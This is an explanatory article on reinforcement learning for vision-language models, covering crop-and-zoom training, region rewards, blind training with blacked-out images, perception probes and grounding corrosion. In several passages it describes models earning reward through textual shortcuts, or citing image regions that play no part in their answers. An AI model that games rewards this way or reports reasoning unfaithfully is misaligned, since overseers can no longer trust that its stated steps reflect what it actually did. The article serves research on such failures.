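The boxes therefore improved without any reward of their own. They still fitted loosely, with an IoU of 0.37 for the 7B model and 0.53 for the 32B. That may not matter much for a crop. A crop that contains the whole target but is twice as wide and twice as high has an IoU of only 0.25, yet the model can still read everything it needs.

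The next table compares ways of training the 7B model.

| Training | V-Star | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Reasoning in text only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Crops allowed, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Bonus for any crop | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Bonus only with a correct answer (DeepEyes) | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming in, yet it still reached 87.4 on V-Star. Training with text alone produced 17.3 of the 18.9 points that DeepEyes gained there. Zheng and colleagues say that looking again at the image is essential for fine detail, and the 8K results support this, since DeepEyes scored 11.8 points more than text-only training. At 4K, however, text-only training scored slightly higher than DeepEyes. It also scored 22 points more than the other model that didn't zoom, so these runs must differ in something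 besides the use of crops.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested crop-and-zoom models with and without the tool. Most of the improvement came from the model itself. Training mainly stopped the tool from doing harm, and did much less to help the model solve questions it couldn't solve without zooming.

Scores also vary a lot between laboratories. When Cao and colleagues tested DeepEyes themselves, it scored 83.3 on V-Star instead of 90.1, while their untrained model scored 75.5 instead of 71.2. These differences are much larger than the gap between SRPO and GRPO.

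Both projects report small gains on ordinary grounding, which neither trained directly. Accuracy on RefCOCO rose from 90.0 to 93.1 with Ground-R1 and from 89.1 to 89.8 with DeepEyes.

### Thinking with Visual Grounding: a reward for the regions

In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) rewarded the regions directly. Their model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, writes a tag whenever its reasoning relies on an important object. The tag contains a short name, such as "blue mug", and either a box or a point, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. The model gets no cropped image back.

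To make the training data, Zhang and colleagues had larger Qwen models answer questions about counting and spatial relations, and kept only reasoning that led to correct answers. A language model listed the objects that the reasoning used, and an agent built on the outlining model SAM 3 located them. Another step inserted the tags into the text without access to the coordinates, so it couldn't invent coordinates. This produced 19,909 examples for a cold start, which was followed by 100 steps of GRPO.

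For the box reward, a small vision-language model first matches the trained model's tags to the listed objects, so the reward isn't purely a fixed rule. A rule then computes the IoU for each listed object, counting omitted objects as 0, and averages the results. If the list contains a mug and a chair, and the model boxes the mug with an IoU of 0.8 but never tags the chair, the reward is 0.4. Tagging an unlisted object, such as a table, doesn't change the reward, because the list may omit useful objects. A cap on the number of tags keeps the model from tagging everything.

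For points, the reward is an F1 score. Suppose the tag refers to three pedestrians, and the model puts two points on one of them and one on another. Two pedestrians are matched, one point is surplus and one pedestrian is missed, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.67. The reward is the same wherever a point falls inside the outline, so it gives less guidance than the IoU of a box.

The reward for a correct answer has a weight of 1, the region reward 0.5 and each of the two format rewards 0.1. Zhang and colleagues rescale the region reward and the combined other rewards separately across the batch before adding them, so that neither dominates only because it varies more.

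The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The first two tests are about counting and the others about spatial relations.

| Test | Untrained | Reasoning, no tags | Boxes, not rewarded | Boxes, rewarded | Points, not rewarded | Points, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench | 33.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| CountQA | 9.9 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| VSR | 56.7 | 51.8 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 65.4 | 64.7 |
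| EmbSpatial | 49.1 | 20.5 | 57.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 60.9 |
| SpatialMQA | 25.4 | 14.2 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| MultihopSpatial | 22.7 | 4.8 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 37.0 |

The models with tags did much better than the untrained model on the spatial tests. On MultihopSpatial they also beat Gemma 3 27B, which scored 30.9. Most of the gain over the untrained model came without the region reward, which raised scores by 0.5 to 2.8 with boxes and made no consistent difference with points. Points did slightly better than boxes at counting, where the model has to tell objects apart but doesn't need their exact extent.

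The model without tags is a poor baseline. It was trained on the same questions and the same reasoning, but its responses grew steadily shorter during reinforcement learning, and it finished below the untrained model on all six tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tags and their format reward gave the other models' responses a structure that kept them from shrinking. That is plausible, since rewarding tags encourages a model to keep writing. Short responses alone don't explain the low scores, though, because Li and colleagues found that models trained to answer directly did better on spatial questions. The model without tags scored 4.8 where the untrained model scored 22.7, which suggests that something else went wrong, perhaps the form of the answers. The large gap between the models with and without tags therefore shows that tags made this training stable, but it is much weaker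 evidence that pointing improves reasoning.

### A theory of rewards with several parts

In all these projects, the reward adds up several parts, often including one for using a tool. Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, analysed such rewards mathematically in April 2026. They model a response as a series of steps in which the model writes a token or calls a tool, and the reward as a weighted sum of K parts. They make four assumptions:

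- The training objective is smooth, so its gradient changes gradually as the parameters change.
- The estimated gradient is right on average, and its variance grows with K and shrinks with the number of answers per question, G.
- There is a fixed limit on how deeply tool calls can be nested.
- Each part of the reward lies between 0 and 1.

The paper's first theorem is that the average squared gradient over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. It shrinks more slowly with more parts and faster with larger groups. GRPO therefore approaches a point where small changes to the model bring no further improvement. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this point is good, and a model that exploits its reward could settle there too. The result is standard and follows from the assumptions, but the effect of K is one of those assumptions. GRPO's clipping also puts kinks in the objective, which therefore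 isn't strictly smooth.

The second theorem bounds how much the model loses if training normalises each part of the reward separately instead of normalising the total. The bound is tight when groups are large and the parts vary independently. Adams and colleagues also conclude that the loss is small when the parts rise and fall together, but their formula gives a looser bound in that case. They support this with a measure of alignment that they report reaching 0.9 in simulations and 0.71 in training, but as they define it, the measure can't exceed 0.5 because it divides the covariances by a variance that includes them twice.

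The third theorem limits how much worse a model does on a new kind of task than on its training tasks. Adams and colleagues use it to explain why Visual-ARFT, a model trained with few examples to search the web and write code, improved by 29.3 points on text questions unlike its training data. One term of the limit is 2 × (maximum reward) × (maximum depth of tool calls) / √G. With a maximum reward of 1, a depth of 3 and G = 16 answers per question, this term alone is 1.5, more than the largest possible gap. Yet they report a predicted gap of 0.062 for a depth of 3. The theorem as stated can't produce that prediction, so it doesn't explain the transfer.

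### Does the answer depend on the region?

Zhang and colleagues' reward checks that the box tagged as the blue mug is on the blue mug, but not that the mug affected the answer. The model may box the right object but reach its answer some other way.

One test is to tamper with the crops. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) replaced them with random noise or crops from the wrong place, or masked the target inside them. These changes had relatively little effect on DeepEyes and a similar model, Pixel-Reasoner. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) replaced the first crop with a plain grey or black image and had a judge decide whether the model then claimed to see the target. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner usually did, but two other models rarely did, so the fault isn't inherent in zooming.

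These results show that the models often didn't need the crop, but the models may still have used the picture. The original image stays in the context, and DeepEyes's high V-Star score without crops makes it quite likely that they found the target there.

If a researcher replaces a crop in a finished response and keeps the later reasoning, that reasoning still contains whatever the model read from the real crop. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) therefore swaps in random crops while the model is still generating its response. It also measures the probability the model gives each possible answer after successive steps, which can reveal a shift too small to change the final answer.

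Comparing answers with and without a crop has another weakness, because a crop both enlarges the evidence and removes its surroundings. *Evidence-Aligned Multimodal On-Policy Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained Visual Understanding* (2026) compared cropping with masking only the evidence in the full image. The two changed the model's predictions at substantially different tokens, so the effect of a crop is a poor substitute for the effect of removing the evidence.

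A better test would mask the cited region in the original image and in any crop, then have the model answer again from the start.

| Change to the image | If the answer depended on the cited region | If it came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the cited region | The answer usually changes | The answer usually stays the same |
| Cover an equally large region elsewhere | The answer usually stays the same | The answer sometimes changes |

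The second row is needed because any grey patch can confuse a model. The test works best on questions with many possible answers, where lucky guesses are rare. It would also suit Zhang and colleagues' models, which receive no crops to alter. If the model gives the same answer and still reasons about a blue mug after the mug is covered, the tag played no part in its reasoning.

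## SeePhys Pro: reinforcement learning with the training images blacked out

Covering part of an image can show whether one answer depended on that part, but finding out whether a model learned anything from its training images requires training a second model without them. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SeePhys Pro*, released in May. They trained models on physics and mathematics questions with every image replaced by a black rectangle, and the models still got better at questions with real images. They also built a benchmark to check whether training narrows the gap between solving a problem from text and solving it from a diagram.

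### One problem in four versions

Xiang and colleagues collected 1,000 physics problems from sources such as textbooks, olympiads and exam papers. Annotators then rewrote and redrew each problem in four versions with the same physics and answer.

Suppose a 12-volt battery is in series with two resistors, R₁ of 4 ohms and R₂ of 2 ohms, and the problem is to find the voltage across R₁, which is 8 volts. At Level 1 the text gives the full problem. At Level 2 a drawing shows how the parts connect, and the text still gives the values. At Level 3 the values appear only as labels on the drawing, so a model that swaps the two resistances gets 4 volts. At Level 4 the whole problem is a single image, with the question in handwriting.

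The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of 15 models and 100 Chinese high-school students. The students and five of the models worked on a subset of 200 problems.

| Level | In the text | In the image | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | Nothing | 49.2 | 54.0 |
| 2 | Values and question | Structure | 46.1 | 58.5 |
| 3 | Question | Structure and values | 38.7 | 59.5 |
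| 4 | Nothing | Everything | 35.8 | 56.0 |

The models lost 13.4 points between Level 1 and Level 4. They lost 7.4 of these at Level 3, where they had to read the quantities from the diagram and match each to the right part. The students did slightly better with diagrams than with text alone.

Qwen-3.5-9B distorts the averages a little. It scored 30.3 on the text version and 47.8 when the structure appeared in a drawing instead, which suggests that something other than physics went wrong with its text answers. Without this model, the average loss at Level 2 would be about 4.5 points instead of 3.0, and the largest loss would still be at Level 3.

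Part of the drop from text to image could come from problems that are hard in either format. Xiang and colleagues therefore looked only at problems that a model had solved from the text. GPT-5.4 solved 64.8 per cent of these when they came as a single image, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 57.4 per cent. These figures probably overstate the effect of switching to images, because a model that solves a problem only some of the time would also fail a few if it answered the text version again.

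Those results are for models from spring 2026, and scores on the benchmark have risen since. For a competition that July, Kwak, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*, combined GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 200 public problems, GPT-5.5 alone scored 72.0 on the text version and 54.0 on the image-only version, while the combined system scored 80.5 and 77.5. On the larger hidden test, the combined system scored 74.5 and 71.3. Most of the narrowing of the gap between the two versions came from turning the figure into text before the models reasoned about it, as R1-Onevision did for its training data. The newer systems can therefore extract most of the information they need from the images, but they do better when a separate step writes it down.

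### Training on black images

For training, Xiang and colleagues gathered about 38,000 physics problems that do not overlap with the benchmark, then used GPT-5-mini to select roughly 8,000 that need their image. They filtered the ViRL39K collection in the same way and kept 22,000 mathematics questions. They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a close relative of GRPO, using four responses per question and a reward for correct answers.

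Each model had two versions. Normal training used the real images. Blind training used black ones and kept the questions, the reward and all other settings the same. Every test used real images. If A₀ is the accuracy before training, then

blind gain = A_blind − A₀

normal gain = A_normal − A₀

blind-gain ratio = blind gain / normal gain

A ratio of 0 means that the whole gain depended on the training images, and a ratio of 1 means that the model gained as much without them. Xiang and colleagues also measure how far training closes the gap between the text version and the image version. If Δ₀ is the gap before training and Δ₁ the gap afterwards, then

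gap closure = (Δ₀ − Δ₁) / Δ₀

A value of 1 means that the gap has closed completely, and a negative value means that it has widened. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B after training on the physics problems.

| | Before training | Normal training | Blind training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, text only | 9.9 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| Level 4, image only | 6.4 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Gap | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

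On the text version, the gain is 11.0 points after blind training, in which the training images are blacked out, and 8.4 points after normal training, so the ratio of blind to normal gain is 1.3. On the image version, the ratio is 1.5. Gap closure is about −1.1 after normal training and −1.3 after blind training.

Blind training led by 2.6 points on the text version, but that is about 21 problems out of 800 and could easily be chance, so it does not show that black images are better than real ones. Still, the real images made no visible contribution to this model's gains, even on problems that exist only as images.

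The widening of the gap should also be interpreted with care, because a model that solves 9.9 per cent of the text problems can't have a gap of more than 9.9 points, and this limit rises as the model improves. The image score was 65 per cent of the text score before training, 59 per cent after normal training and 62 per cent after blind training. By this measure the gap changed much less, but neither kind of training narrowed it.

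Xiang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to general problem solving, such as choosing the right law, handling equations and giving an answer reliably. These skills help at all four levels, whereas better reading of diagrams should have helped most at Levels 3 and 4.

### How an unanswerable question can teach

A question without its image may not contain enough information to determine the answer, but a model can still learn from patterns in a large collection of such questions.

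When the drawing of the same circuit is blacked out, the text still gives the 12-volt battery and asks for the voltage across R₁, with the options 4, 8, 18 and 24 volts. Random guessing is right a quarter of the time, but a model that knows no resistor in this circuit can have more than 12 volts across it can rule out two options and be right half the time. Over many such questions, responses that apply this rule earn the reward twice as often as random guesses, so training favours them. The rule also helps later, when the model can see the circuit.

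A model can also learn from questions without answer options. Exam problems follow templates, use familiar angles and round numbers, and have answers in a limited range, so a model can sometimes reach the right number by assuming a typical diagram and working through the standard solution. If one response in a group of four does so, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four fail, the group contributes nothing, so most wrong guesses do no harm.

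Xiang and colleagues ran several controls to test this explanation.

- **Deleting text.** With a quarter of the training text deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B's blind gain on MathVerse was about 26.6 points. With all of it deleted, the gain was nearly zero. On MMK12, a set of school mathematics questions, it fell from about 19.0 points to less than one. The final figures are unsurprising, since a model with a black image and no text has no question to answer. The steady decline on the way there is better evidence that the gains came from the text.
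- **Deleting one kind of text.** They separately removed the options, numbers, formulas, background and other parts of the questions. In mathematics the options were a clear source of the gain. In physics most of the blind gains survived whichever part they removed, so the useful clues seem to be spread across the whole text.
- **Varying the share of black images.** They blacked out between 10 and 90 per cent of the training images. Early gains stayed positive and followed no steady trend. If the model had been reacting to black images as such, the gains should have changed steadily with their number. They should also have fallen steadily if the real images had been doing much of the teaching.
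- **Waiting until the model had learned the format.** After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was earning 90 per cent of the format reward, it gained another 21.2 points on MMK12 with normal training and 19.1 with blind training. On MathVerse it gained 9.6 and 3.9. Learning to put the answer in the right place therefore can't explain all of the blind gain.

The last control also gives some evidence that the real images helped, since they more than doubled the later gain on MathVerse. They added very little on MMK12, although GPT-5-mini had selected the training questions for both tests because they seemed to need an image.

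Normal training was also clearly better than training with blacked-out images for Qwen3-VL-4B on two outside physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can learn something useful from real images on visually demanding problems. They compare the highest gain each run reached on the test questions, which overstates the gains from both kinds of training but shouldn't favour either.

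In January 2026, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found hints of the same effect. *Thinking with Deltas* reported that removing the images, or using blank ones, barely lowered GRPO's performance and raised the MathVista score of a related algorithm, DAPO, by 3.5 per cent. They proposed changing the training objective as a remedy.

### Blank images, wrong images and missing text

A study from April 2026 took the idea further by giving the model the wrong picture. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on the 2,100 training problems of Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 geometry problems. They corrupted the training data in three ways:

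- a blank image in place of the real one
- a random image from another problem
- the real image, with the conditions and the question removed from the text

A model trained on such data has to hallucinate the missing facts, and it gets the reward whenever the made-up facts happen to lead to the right answer. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks, with intact questions and images.

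| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Normal | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| Text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

Training on corrupted data gave the 3B model about half of the normal gain and the 7B model nearly all of it. For the 7B model, random images beat the correct ones by only 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues emphasise this lead, but random images did better on MathVerse and MathVista and worse on MathVision. Chance variation between runs would explain this pattern as well as a real advantage would.

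SeePhys Pro attributes the difference between the two model sizes to the number of lucky correct answers. On Geometry3K with blank images, the untrained 3B model solved 7.6 per cent of the problems and the untrained 7B model 9.7 per cent. At 9.7 per cent, at most about 40 per cent of groups of five responses would contain a correct one. The model would therefore learn nothing from most questions, but the rest are apparently enough. After training, the 3B model solved 10.4 per cent and the 7B model 14.1 per cent.

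Zhang and colleagues then repeated the blank-image experiment with two other training sets: MMR1-V0, which contains 7,000 mixed visual mathematics problems, and CLEVR, the pictures of coloured shapes that R1-Onevision used. The table shows the gain in points over the untrained model, averaged over the same four benchmarks.

| Training questions | 3B, real images | 3B, blank images | 7B, real images | 7B, blank images |
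|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| MMR1-V0 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| CLEVR | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Training with real images did better in five of the six pairs, so the images probably contribute something. But models always made at least half of the gain without them. The CLEVR row is also relevant to R1-Onevision, whose mathematics scores rose after reinforcement learning on the same kind of question. Models improve at mathematics even when they can't see the shapes, so the benefit probably comes mostly from practice in reasoning and answering.

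Normal training also helped mainly on questions with a lot of text. MathVerse sorts its questions by how much of the information is in the text. Normal training on Geometry3K raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on the questions with the most text and by 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two groups that depend most on the image. This matches the widening gap between text and image in SeePhys Pro.

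#### Blind training is different from blind testing

A more common check is to remove the images at test time. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark released in October, reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6 per cent of its 522 tasks with the images and other media, and 6.6 per cent without them. Many of the passes without media were lucky guesses on questions with only two possible answers. This is good evidence that the tasks need their images, but it doesn't show where the model learned to do them.

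Zhang and colleagues ran both checks on the same models. The 7B model trained on blank images scored 53.2 with real test images and 31.5 with blank ones, so it relied heavily on images when it answered. Its ability to read them came from earlier training, and reinforcement learning improved its use of that information. Blind gains therefore mean that a model learns little from the images in this stage of training, even though it still uses images to answer.

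In the same tests, however, the untrained 3B model scored slightly higher on MathVision without images (18.9) than with them (18.2). The difference is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that images can hinder smaller models, but the similar scores do suggest that MathVision is a poor test of whether a model like this can interpret images.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning improves perception

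The best evidence on the other side comes from an October 2025 geometry study, *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built its benchmark, MathLens, from 926 problems that each already had a formal list of facts, such as which angles are equal and which lines are parallel. From each list they produced a diagram, a written description with the same information, and about seven "perception probes", which are short two-option questions about individual facts, for example which of two angles measures 50 degrees. They also altered each diagram in several ways without changing the answer, for instance by rotating it, renaming the points or adding irrelevant lines.

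They found that reinforcement learning improved perception in all the models they studied. It also made the models more consistent, meaning they more often gave the same answer to different versions of a diagram. Supervised training on images with written reasoning worsened both perception and consistency.

The next table gives consistency in per cent for seven models, six of them built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Applying the gap idea from SeePhys Pro to the published MathLens scores, the last two columns show how many more points each model scored with the written description than with the diagram.

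| Model | Consistency, untrained | After supervised stage | After reinforcement learning | Text–diagram gap before reinforcement learning | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker | 31.0 | – | 37.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| R1-ShareVL | 31.0 | – | 41.3 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| R1-Onevision | 31.0 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Vision-R1 | 31.0 | 21.1 | 39.4 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 46.9 | 23.1 | 18.0 |
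| OVR | 31.0 | 42.9 | 49.9 | 27.5 | 26.7 |
| GLM-4.1V | 39.7 | – | 62.8 | −4.7 | 9.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised consistency every time, by 4.5 points or more. R1-Onevision still finished below the untrained model, because reinforcement learning did not fully reverse the damage from its supervised stage. The gap narrowed in four models, though only slightly in two of them, and widened in three.

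The gains in perception were also uneven. VL-Rethinker, which had no supervised stage, improved from 65.6 to 81.7 per cent at judging whether points lie on the same circle and from 49.0 to 60.6 per cent at judging whether lines are parallel. Its accuracy at judging whether two segments have equal length fell from 57.4 to 50.0 per cent, which is chance level. Chung and colleagues suggest that models struggle when the mark that carries the information is far from the thing it describes. This would fit the losses at Level 3 of SeePhys Pro, where models must match each label to the right part of a diagram.

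These results don't contradict the blind gains as much as they seem to. Chung and colleagues trained no models, so they had no blind control, and a model trained on black images might have improved on the probes too. This is plausible because, in their own results, ReVisual-R1's supervised stage raised accuracy on reading angle sizes from 68.1 to 82.3 per cent using only text. They think this was partly because the model learned to check its first impression, since phrases such as "Wait" were more frequent in answers that training had corrected. A model can read a diagram better by looking again, without having learned anything new about diagrams.

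Chung and colleagues also warn that the public models differ in training data and settings as well as method, so method alone can't explain the differences between them. Better perception did not remove the errors that appear when models have to combine the skills. As the models improved, a growing share of their remaining mistakes came on problems where they answered the probes correctly and could solve the written version but failed with the diagram.

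How much a model can gain without images also depends on the training questions. In October 2026, *Same Reward, Different Skills* reported that blind training recovered much of the gain on Geometry3K but essentially none on scenes where the model cannot answer without the image.

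## Counterfactual coordinate scenes: tasks that cannot be answered without looking

Blind gains might mean that reinforcement learning is poor at teaching perception, or only that a model can earn the reward on ordinary questions without perceiving much. Ye, Jiang and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They first repeated the blind-training experiment (reinforcement learning with the training images blacked out) on geometry problems. Then they built questions that a model can rarely answer without the image, and trained on those with ordinary GRPO.

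### Geometry problems without their diagrams

Ye and colleagues trained the 3B Qwen2.5-VL for 100 steps on 1,288 problems from Geometry3K, with the vision encoder frozen and a reward for correct answers. They ran four versions, which differed only in what came with each question: the real diagram, a caption written by the untrained model without seeing the question, a plain grey image, or nothing. The table shows how many points each version gained on 601 test problems, averaged over three runs. The untrained model solved 17.5 per cent of these problems with the real diagrams and 9.0 per cent with grey images.

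| Training input | Gain, real test images | Gain, grey test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 1.9 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Grey image | 12.5 | 1.4 |

Training on grey images produced 52 per cent of the normal gain. For the 7B model it produced 78 per cent, but this figure comes from one run of each kind, and the uncertainty from the test questions alone spans 64 to 92 per cent. The April 2026 study of corrupted training data found much the same on these problems. Learning to state an answer readably may explain part of the gain from grey training, since about a third of the 3B model's gain came from the 104 problems where the untrained model didn't state its answer readably. It can't explain all of the gain, because grey training still produced half of the normal gain on the other 497 problems.

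### Three questions about one point

A higher geometry score doesn't show which skill improved, so Ye and colleagues built tests from coordinate plots with labelled points. In one plot of eight points, the lowest is K8, at (−1, −1). They can ask for K8's x-coordinate in three ways.

| Task | What the model is told | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | The name K8, with an arrow marking the point | Read the value |
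| Find-and-bind | The name K8 | Find K8, then read the value |
| Discovery | Only that it is the lowest point | Work out which point is meant, find it and read the value |

Each plot has a counterfactual twin, a copy with one fact changed. In K8's twin, the point is at (6, −1). It is still the lowest point and the question is identical, but the answer changes from −1 to 6. A model that ignores the image and always gives the same answer to the same text can't get both versions right, so its pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers right, is zero.

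After the Geometry3K training, the 3B model's pair accuracy on cued readout rose from 32.0 per cent by 14.3 points with real training images and by 13.8 points with grey ones. On named points, it started at 45.5 per cent, then gained 1.8 points with real images and lost 2.8 with grey ones. The model became better at reading a marked value, and learned this about as well without diagrams, but it did not become noticeably better at locating points.

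### Grounding corrosion

Ye and colleagues then trained the 3B model on Geometry3K for 400 steps, with real images throughout. Its benchmark score stayed high, but the model gradually lost some of its existing ability to find things in an image, an effect they call grounding corrosion. The table gives both scores in per cent for two runs.

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
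|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 44.7 |
| 300 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

Most of the geometry gain came in the first 100 steps, before scores on named points began to fall. The next 300 steps added 0.5 and 2.5 points on geometry but lowered the named-point scores by 7.0 and 5.2 points. Stopping at step 200, when the geometry score was highest, would have avoided nearly all of that drop. The final named-point scores are 4 to 5 points below the untrained model's, a real but moderate loss.

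The cause is unclear, because these runs differed from the shorter ones in more than length. They also trained the vision encoder, used unfiltered problems and added a format reward. Changes to the encoder may well have contributed, but they can't be the only cause. The three grey-trained models had frozen encoders, and each still failed 45 to 51 named-point pairs that the untrained model had solved, while solving 22 to 24 that it had failed. The three mostly failed the same pairs. On 40 images all three were wrong, and on 39 of those they gave the same wrong answer, most often 1 where the correct answer was −1. That looks like a shared habit, such as dropping a minus sign or counting one grid mark too far. Geometry answers are mostly positive lengths and angles, so practice on them might encourage dropping the sign, though Ye and colleagues don't test this.

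Other groups have seen similar losses. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), training the 7B Qwen2.5-VL only on reasoning problems raised its mathematics scores but lowered its score for outlining objects on LISA from 65.1 to 57.6. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in newer models. They trained Qwen3-VL on one subject at a time and tested it on ten other benchmarks. In the worst case, plain GRPO raised the 2B model's score on a set of medical questions to 99.8 per cent but cut its score on a counting test by two-thirds. The average over the ten benchmarks hardly showed this drop, because scores on science and reasoning rose in the same runs. Under a relative of GRPO, InternVL3.5 lost 43 per cent on its worst benchmark and Gemma 4 lost 48 per cent.

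Kumar and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to penalise the model during training for changing its next-token predictions on sequences of random tokens. This kept the worst loss between 0.1 and 9.1 per cent across three sizes of Qwen3-VL and three subjects. The random sequences contain no images, so they never pass through the vision encoder. If the penalty protects counting, much of the damage probably happens in the language model.

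### Necessary and learnable

Ye and colleagues explain both findings by what the model has to do to earn the reward. If it can answer correctly from the wording of a question and the usual range of answers, GRPO reinforces that behaviour, even with the right image in the prompt. Their rule for designing better questions, which they call visual resolvability, is that the image must be necessary for a correct answer and the model must already succeed some of the time.

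The second condition matters because the accuracy reward teaches GRPO nothing when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of five answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

This is 94 per cent for p = 0.5, 41 per cent for p = 0.1 and 5 per cent for p = 0.01.

Ye and colleagues had the untrained 7B model answer each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without. The difference between the two success rates measures how necessary the image is. On their constructed questions, only 133 of 46,080 answers given without the image were correct. For 92.9 per cent of the questions, the image helped and the model got some but not all of its 16 answers with the image right.

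The same idea requires a correction for guessing when applied to public benchmarks. On the multiple-choice questions in BLINK, a perception test, the 3B model scored 49.3 per cent with images and 40.9 without, while guessing gives 37.7. On those in MathVerse it scored 46.5 with images and 39.4 without, while guessing gives 26.0. Counting only what it scores above guessing, the model keeps about a quarter of its score without images on BLINK and two-thirds on MathVerse, so MathVerse is much easier to answer without looking. Without the correction, the model keeps about five-sixths of its score on both.

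For training, Ye and colleagues generated 720 scenes of 8 or 12 points, each with a twin. Each image came with a discovery question and a question asking only for the label of the right point, for a total of 2,880 prompts. In a third of the pairs the target moves, as K8 does. In another third a different point becomes the target, and in the rest the image changes but the answer doesn't. Half the reward is for the correct answer and half for the format. The reward doesn't compare the twins, so the pairing affects only the data.

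### Results on denser scenes

The researchers trained the 7B model on these prompts, with the vision encoder and projector frozen, and tested it on new scenes with 20 points, more than in any training scene. The table gives percentage accuracy on single questions. Cued readout and find-and-bind never appeared in training. The grey-trained control stopped at 30 steps, so the fair comparison is between the two middle columns.

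| Task, 20 points | Untrained | Grey images, 30 steps | Real images, 30 steps | Real images, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | 61.0 | 64.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| Find-and-bind | 62.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Discovery | 42.5 | 38.5 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| Naming the right point | 82.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

Training on real images doubled the discovery score, while training on grey images gave none of that gain. Across four seeds, real images led by 33.5 to 38.0 points after 30 steps. The design nearly guarantees this gap, since a model given only grey images almost never earns the accuracy reward. The improvement on denser scenes and on question types absent from training is more informative.

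With grey images at test time, the trained model scored zero on discovery. This slightly exaggerates its dependence on the image, because the model answered 0 when it saw no plot, and 0 is never a correct coordinate in these scenes. Guessing at random among the 14 possible values would have scored about 7 per cent.

The training reward passed 97 per cent of its maximum by step 13, just after the model had seen every prompt once. On a separate development set of 20-point scenes, discovery rose from 67.5 per cent after 10 steps to 91.0 per cent after 100. Stopping training when the reward levelled off would have missed a large part of that gain.

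#### Finding or reading?

The table suggests that the model mainly learned to read coordinates, although the name "discovery" implies that it mainly learned to find the right point. Before training, it could name the right point 82.5 per cent of the time. When told the name, it gave the right coordinate only 62.0 per cent of the time, and the arrow didn't help. Its main difficulty was evidently judging where a point lay against the axes. Training raised naming accuracy by 16 points and coordinate accuracy by 33. If the two steps were independent, discovery accuracy would be about 0.825 × 0.620 = 51 per cent before training and 0.985 × 0.950 = 94 per cent after it. The measured scores are somewhat lower, at 42.5 and 87.5 per cent, but they rose by about the same amount.

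The model also got better at identifying points. On the 35 test questions where the untrained model couldn't name the right point, it got 5 discovery answers right before training and 22 after 30 steps with real images. Training with grey images left the number at 5.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced the discovery questions in training with find-and-bind questions and kept the naming questions. The resulting models scored 69.5 to 72.0 per cent on discovery, compared with 73.0 to 76.0 per cent for models trained on discovery questions, so a model can evidently learn the two parts separately and combine them.

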